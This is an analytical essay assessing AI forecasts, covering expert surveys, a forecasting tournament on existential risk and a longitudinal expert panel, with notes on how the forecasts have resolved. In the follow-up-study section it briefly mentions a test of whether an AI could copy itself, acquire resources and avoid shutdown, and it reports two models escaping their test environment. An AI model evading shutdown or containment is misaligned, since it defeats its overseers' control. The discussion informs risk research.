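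Respondents also gave their chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who got this wording gave a chance of at least 10%. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the figure was 51% across all three wordings of the question, just over the half needed to bring the median to 10%.

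## Survey milestones for tasks done on a computer

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the same researchers also forecast dates for much smaller achievements, and many of those dates have passed. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks and four occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of achieving 20 of the tasks within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in 2022 and 2023.

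Each respondent saw only four tasks, so the 2016 samples were small. The forecast for a bestselling novel came from 27 people and the one for publishable theorems from 31. By 2023 each task had about 250 answers.

### Ten forecasts and their results

The table below gives two dates from 2016 for most tasks. The first, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), is the median answer from people asked to name the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do the task. The second is the combined forecast, which also includes answers from people who gave probabilities for fixed years. The 2022 dates are median answers, so they are comparable with the first 2016 date.

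Most of the verdicts, and the 2022 dates, come from Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades all 32 tasks. The verdict on the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025). The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human entrant scored 90.

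| What AI had to do (survey wording, slightly shortened) | 2016, median answer | 2016, combined | 2022, median answer | What happened | Result against 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | Not done by June 2023 (Alexander) | Late |
| Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort, given only a specification and examples | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | Done in 2021 (Alexander) | Early |
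| Write a high-school history essay that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | Done by 2023 (Alexander) | On time or early |
| Translate about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | Not done by June 2023 (Alexander), almost certainly since | Roughly on time |
| Defeat the best Go players, training on no more games than they have played | 2024 | 2034 | 2032 | Not done by June 2023 (Alexander) | Unsettled |
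| Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | AI songs have reached smaller charts | Disputed |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2046 | 2049 | 2032 | No clear test | Unsettled |
| Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | Done in 2025 (Shao and colleagues) | About 25 years early |
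| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and generate the theorems too | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | Major proofs in 2026, of statements that people had posed | Early, with conditions in dispute |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | 2066 | 2096 to 2140, by region | – | Not done | Not yet due |

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on which of the two 2016 dates is used. Go is overdue by the median answer, but the combined forecast for it is 2034. Another of the 32 tasks was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals in July 2019, and Alexander reports that all three judges accepted this as meeting the milestone. The median answer had been 2019 and the combined forecast early 2020. *Forecasting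 AI Progress* uses a different averaging method, which puts the same survey's forecast at mid-2021. The respondents' forecast was therefore right, slightly too late or two years too late, depending on how their answers are summarized.

### Disputes over wording

It is fairly safe to count the Python milestone as met, though the task is less simple than it looks. It supposes a system that has only a specification of a sorted list and some examples, and a respondent in 2016 may well have imagined a program working out the algorithm for itself. A language model trained on public code was trained on many copies of quicksort and may just be reproducing it. But the wording doesn't rule out earlier training, and models now write programs far too large and specific to have been copied.

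The essay milestone is ambiguous because it refers to "plagiarism detectors". These originally looked for copied text, which a language model can easily avoid producing. Many schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If that software counts, whether AI has met the milestone depends on which detector a school uses.

The song had only to be "good enough" for the Top 40. Chart success is an imperfect test of that, because it also depends on promotion and on people's curiosity about a machine that sings. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. That chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, and few people still buy downloads, so it is weak evidence about the Top 40. The 2019 survey asked instead for a song that "reaches" the Top 40, which is easier to check but makes the forecast partly about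 marketing and public taste.

The bestseller milestone has the same difficulty, and an author who used AI may not admit it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality, estimated from readers' ratings, fell. Quality rose among the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category, but not among the top 100. Since bestsellers come from the top of the market, this suggests that AI wasn't yet improving the books that compete for the list. The findings don't show whether a laboratory could produce a good enough book if it tried. Researchers moved their forecast for the milestone from the late 2040s in 2016 to about 2030 in 2023.

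Besides producing publishable proofs, the theorem task requires AI to do so routinely, without human help, and to generate the theorems itself. The Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture are both important enough for any journal, but people posed them long ago. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 was also AI-assisted, so a strict judge could call the milestone unmet. AI would still be ahead of the forecasts if it met every condition by 2040, since even the 2023 respondents, who knew about ChatGPT, thought it would take 22 years.

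Judges sometimes disagree about whether a milestone has been met. One task was to outperform professional testers on "all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge. Zhang and colleagues count this as achieved in March 2020, when Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but Alexander still listed it as unmet in 2023. The benchmark covers 57 games, and Atari's console had hundreds. Alexander's own verdicts are also inconsistent. He marked speech transcription and making a video from a new angle as done in his table for the 2016 survey, but as not done in his table for the 2022 survey.

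### Tasks that nobody attempts

Survey respondents forecast when a task will become feasible, which may be before any laboratory does it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, therefore allowed laboratories a year after the forecast date to achieve the task publicly. This allowance is reasonable for tasks that laboratories want to do, but they may never attempt an unprofitable one.

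Go is probably such a case. Survey respondents were told that AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in the career of Lee Sedol, the champion it beat. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, after 4.9 million games of practice (Silver and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). That was still about a hundred times as many as the milestone allows. A company whose program can already beat everybody has little commercial reason to build one that needs less practice.

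The unmet milestone for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, is harder to explain. University teams with modest computing power have won the game's AI competition in most years, so a large company might have met the milestone if it had tried. But Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers thought deep learning was poorly suited to the game. The milestone may be unmet both because the task is difficult and because no large company has taken an interest in it.

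To make the forecasts checkable, at least in principle, Zhang and colleagues asked in their 2019 survey when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Respondents therefore had to predict what companies would choose to do and disclose, as well as what their machines could do. The new condition should have made the dates later, but 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier. The Putnam date moved 29 years earlier, so researchers had recognised that their first forecast was bad well before a model was tested on the exam.

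### Forecasting things that had already happened

AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI had already done them, so that it could compare survey rounds. In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though the AI program Pluribus had done so in 2019. The median respondent expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, though Alexander judges that it could do so in 2021.

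Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and imagined a harder task. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that the judges thought ChatGPT was the first to manage. ChatGPT launched less than four months after the survey closed, but the median forecasts for these tasks ranged from four to ten years. The error was larger than Alexander suggests, because the survey defined a task as already feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, which made "now" the correct answer for all five.

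His explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of a task. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten and very hard ones about 50. In 2022 they used similar numbers, even though six years had passed. The typical forecast year moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

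This makes the success of the 2016 essay forecast less impressive. "Seven years" happened to be right in 2016, but a group that always says seven years will be right about once, and will seem accurate if only that forecast is checked.

### The job of AI researcher

The most consequential forecast is about the respondents' own job, because machines that can do AI research may speed up everything else on the list. In 2016, respondents who were asked to name years gave median dates of 2041 for a 10% chance that AI researchers could be automated and 2066 for a 50% chance. Those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years were more doubtful, with medians of 1% within 20 years and 10% within 50. Combining both sets of answers gave dates ranging from 2096 for respondents with a first degree from Europe to 2140 for those with one from North America.

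The forecast date for automating AI research moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but it was still later than the date for HLMI. These answers are inconsistent, since HLMI includes every task in AI research. Questions about occupations generally produced later dates, but respondents also seem to have thought their own work was especially hard to automate. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice in 2023, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. Researchers know the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing, and they may also want to believe their work is special.

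A job also involves more than its most visible tasks. In 2023 respondents thought it would be 12 years before AI could replicate a published machine-learning study, and 19 before it could turn a one-sentence research question into a paper good enough for a leading conference. AI researchers do both tasks, but they also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

In September 2026, a post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the choice of experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power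 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by 24 recruited experts.

Anthropic's 26% doesn't measure how close AI is to the survey's milestone, because Claude worked under human supervision and the milestone requires unaided machines. Claude could have "led" work without doing it better or more cheaply than a person, and Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models. The share can also rise without AI replacing anybody, if Claude runs thousands of extra experiments that no human would have had time for.

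A 26% share implies only a modest increase in speed. If AI did 26% of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. This helps explain why Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two statements are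 hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or he was using a looser standard.

On this evidence, AI researchers cannot yet be fully automated. But the 2016 respondents who gave full automation a 1% chance within 20 years were almost certainly too confident that it wouldn't happen. For the 2066 forecast to be about right, progress would have to slow enormously after a year in which AI went from leading almost none of one laboratory's research to leading a quarter of it. That could happen if the remaining work is much harder, as it was with self-driving cars, but it probably won't.

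### From tasks to HLMI

Of the ten tasks in the table with forecasts from 2016, three were completed early, counting the theorems. Two were roughly on time and one was late. Three are unsettled, and the last is not yet due. Against the 2022 dates, all five completed tasks were early, again counting the theorems.

Levermore scored the median answers for all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten, while the respondents had expected about nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.19. He later changed his mind about two tasks, which worsened the score to 0.21, still better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Making all the waiting times 1.5 times longer or shorter raised his original score to 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31. So the 2016 respondents had a useful idea of both the general pace and which tasks would come first,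 at least for the first few years.

His check came too soon to reveal the researchers' worst mistakes, which were about mathematics. Any count made today also favours early arrivals, because a task forecast for 2050 can have arrived early by 2026 but can't yet be late. A count of "three early and one late" may therefore make researchers look more biased towards late dates than they are.

In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for AI proving publishable theorems was 2059, only two years before the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents evidently expected research mathematics to be one of the last things machines mastered. AI is now producing publishable proofs three decades earlier than forecast, which is good evidence that the 2016 HLMI date was too late for intellectual work.

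We can't move the HLMI forecast 30 years earlier too, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. If mathematics was due in 2059 and some kind of manual work in 2061, solving mathematics in 2026 leaves the HLMI date at 2061, unless the AI that solves mathematics also helps with the manual work. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for individual milestones and their dates for HLMI. Respondents don't seem to have worked out their HLMI dates from the tasks, so correcting the task dates doesn't tell us how to correct the HLMI dates.

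The order in which researchers expected machines to master these tasks may matter more than the average error of their forecasts. In 2016 the combined forecast was that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, and match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2050. If researchers misjudged which tasks are hard, the last obstacle to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could be something they expected to be easy.

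## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT launched. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the monthly expert panel, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and paid them to argue with one another. This was more demanding than an AI Impacts survey, in which researchers answer alone and nobody challenges their reasoning.

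The institute also asked dozens of shorter-term questions, and some of the answers are now known. Those answers make it possible to compare how experts and superforecasters did on the same AI questions, which none of the surveys allowed.

### How the tournament worked

The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week over 12 to 16 weeks (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, 2022). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

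The organisers had team members vote on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and paid the winners cash prizes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes this in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers wanted people to persuade each other "in the right direction", but team members could vote only for what they found convincing, which was not necessarily right.

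The organisers couldn't wait until 2050 or 2100 to pay forecasters, and they couldn't pay anyone if humanity died out. For questions about dates after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to find the truth, the best way to guess their answers is to look for the truth yourself.

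Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method by randomly assigning some forecasters to it. Those forecasters were as accurate as forecasters scored against actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try hard. It is weaker evidence that the method makes forecasts of extinction accurate, because if most participants share a mistake, a forecaster can score well by predicting that mistake.

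### The gap on AI risk

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
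| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Scientists can estimate from past impacts how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI.

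The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after advanced AI arrived, not about whether it would arrive. On a question that defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities, the experts gave a date of 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

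The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed similarly about the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy will probably also doubt that it can kill everyone.

Opinions varied widely within each group. Among the fifth of AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the median forecast for the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, lower than the typical superforecaster's. Among the corresponding fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. Hadshar suggests that readers might give these forecasts more weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events. But the expert figure comes from five people. Superforecasters were also better overall at predicting others'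 forecasts only because they were better at predicting one another's, which may just mean that they know one another well.

Both samples were unusual. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quote the full report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, so the experts were probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Their absence may have made the superforecasters' median slightly too high.

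The wording may matter even more. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. Some people had chosen the lowest number on the list, so the second answer isn't necessarily better, but a framing effect this large makes it hard to take either answer literally. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, or at least with the subject, so the effect on them would probably be smaller.

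Although their estimates differed, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction matters, because it applies to everyone alive.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Between the first and last stages, the experts' median forecast of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio fell by about a third, from 12 to about 8.

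Even this may not have been the result of persuasion. Karger points out that news during those months could have reassured the experts. The median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the experts who dropped out were more worried than those who stayed. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

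The organisers had expected forecasts to move more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs because forecasts about the distant future were unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they report that participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

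The second finding shows that these participants misjudged their colleagues. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would give the same pattern of forecasts. The explanation applies equally to sceptics, who faced no more risk of embarrassment over 2100 than anyone else.

Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant recalled waiting more than a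 week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

### The follow-up with concerned and sceptical forecasters

The institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of the concerned group.

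This time the participants concentrated on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
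|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks the groups' estimates were still far apart. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, so unfamiliarity with the concerned group's arguments is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. The typical concerned participant spent 31 hours, so the study provides weaker evidence about whether that group had listened to the sceptics.

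The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

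The effect is so small partly because the sceptics were almost sure the answer would be no. Karger says they gave a yes about a 1% chance, and a yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For the weighted average of the two outcomes to stay at 0.1%, a no could lower their estimate only to about 0.09% (0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%). They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the answer, even though a yes would change their minds considerably. The escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in July 2026 is the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics said they wanted, but it falls well short of an AI that can keep itself running while people try to stop it.

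The groups were closer on longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

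Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities, as well as mental ones, to do severe harm. Others started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of others. Benchmark results due by 2030 are unlikely to settle which is the better guide to the risk from AI.

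### The forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

Three of the questions were about benchmarks. MATH has problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought each result was.

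| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in less than three years.

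Both groups probably also underestimated spending. The median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and about $65 million among experts. A leak put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $63 million. Forecasters who underestimated spending would naturally underestimate progress too.

### Whether experts are the better guides

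The experts came closer on all four AI results, though they gave each less than a 50% chance. If the results were independent, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the groups' forecasts. But the same improvement in language models probably explains most of the results, and a single question would favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

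The experts' advantage did not hold across the full set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress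 in technology and AI happened to advance quickly. There are too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

Individual participants in the tournament did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Cautious forecasts score well on most questions of this kind and very badly on the few where something changes quickly. The overall tie between the two groups therefore isn't a good reason to ignore the experts' better forecasts on AI.

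It is reasonable to give experts somewhat more weight on questions about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, but not to rely on a single expert. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, a much larger difference than the one between the groups.

### Whether short-range accuracy supports a risk estimate

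The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. If the people who forecast 2024 best had also been the most worried about 2100, that would have been a reason to worry more.

This result supports neither side, and it is not very surprising. Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made nearly the same short-term forecasts, so the two groups were bound to get similar scores. Most of the 38 questions also weren't about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen has no obvious connection with judging whether people can control a superintelligence.

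Underestimating AI's progress can explain only part of why the superforecasters gave a lower probability of extinction than the experts did. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. This was more than four times their earlier figure, but still only half of what the experts gave without that assumption. The rest of the gap depends on beliefs that no benchmark has tested.

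The case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates because of their track record is no stronger. That record comes mainly from questions that resolved within two years, not from forecasts over 78 years or of events that have never happened.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1 on timing, but it would depend on one philosopher's judgement. The two groups could also still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

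## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament collected its forecasts over a few months, and many of them were soon out of date. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. It also repeats some old questions to see whether opinions have changed.

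### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues looked for experts whom a government would be likely to consult. Of the 339 who answered at least one of the first three questionnaires, 119 were AI policy researchers, 76 were computer scientists, 76 came from the AI industry and 68 were economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

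Each questionnaire has five or six questions, and participants are asked to give written reasons for their answers. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. In the first three waves, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each questionnaire and the typical superforecaster spent 90.

Few of the people on the institute's lists took part. Only 57 of 1,640 industry professionals did, or about 3%, compared with 11% of policy researchers. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents.

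Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving company staff about twice as much weight and people with ties to effective altruism less than half as much. The main results hardly changed, so they probably don't depend on the panel having too many effective altruists. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the company researchers who know most about unreleased models are also too busy to answer, giving their colleagues extra weight doesn't add that knowledge to the forecasts.

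### The first forecasts

| Subject | Starting point | Median expert, 2030 | Median expert, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | – |
| US electricity that AI consumes | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% | – |
| Adults who turn to AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 19% | 75% | – |

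Experts in the four fields gave much the same answers. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them, although the experts and superforecasters in the tournament had disagreed widely about extinction. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

The figure for work hours may be too low because panelists saw a baseline of 2%, which came from an early draft of a study. The later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who forecast 18% because she expected use to grow ninefold would have forecast 37% if she had seen the later midpoint.

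The forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 looks ambitious. Murphy and colleagues estimated that Americans take 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Waymo's half a million rides a week are about 0.5% of that, roughly double its share in the spring of 2025. To reach 20%, self-driving cars would have to double their share about every nine months for four years. That would be very fast growth, even with other companies contributing, and the experts may have repeated the 2016 Stanford panel's mistake of expecting self-driving cars to spread too quickly.

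For most quantities, each expert gave a best guess and a range that she thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's figures, pooled the curves, and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Across all such questions, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total uncertainty, and disagreement between them made up 51%. In the forecast for work hours, for example, the typical expert's own range was 9% to 28%, while the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%.

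A reader who knew which expert's forecast to trust could ignore the disagreement among experts, but 49% of the variance would remain. Because the width of a range grows with the square root of the variance, her range would still be about 70% as wide as before.

### The scenario question

One of the institute's first headline results came from a badly designed question. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of three levels AI might reach by the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into days, weeks or months, while robots fix the plumbing in any home in the world. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

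Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as a record label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have chosen "slow", as would someone who expected all these things to happen. Calling this scenario "slow" may also have persuaded some panelists that it was the least they should expect.

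Each scenario also combines intellectual and physical abilities, which may not advance together. In the slow scenario, human-run laboratories still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs, but AI has already gone beyond this scenario in mathematics. By 2030, AI could reach the rapid scenario's level in research while household robots stay at the slow scenario's level, and the panelists would then have to decide which mattered more.

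The most serious fault was that the institute had not asked for a probability at all. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would say so if it were, and b the share who would say so if it were not. The share that a forecaster should expect is then

s = pa + (1 − p)b

If panelists always agreed about what had happened, the share expected to say that progress was rapid would equal the probability of rapid progress. But experts disagree even about what AI can do now. If 90% of them would recognise rapid progress when it happened and 15% would see it when it hadn't, an expected share of 23% would imply only about an 11% chance of rapid progress. If 23% would see rapid progress whether or not it had happened, the same expected share would be consistent with no chance at all.

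In December 2025, after criticism from readers, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute also corrected that post. The commenter thanked a blogger called titotal for explaining the error.

The corrected figure is a valid forecast of what panelists will think, but a poor guide to how likely rapid progress is. The error doesn't affect the panel's other forecasts, which are mostly ordinary probabilities and quantities. The institute had also used the 23% to show that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and other answers still support that conclusion. The median expert, for example, expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030. A few months earlier Dario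 Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

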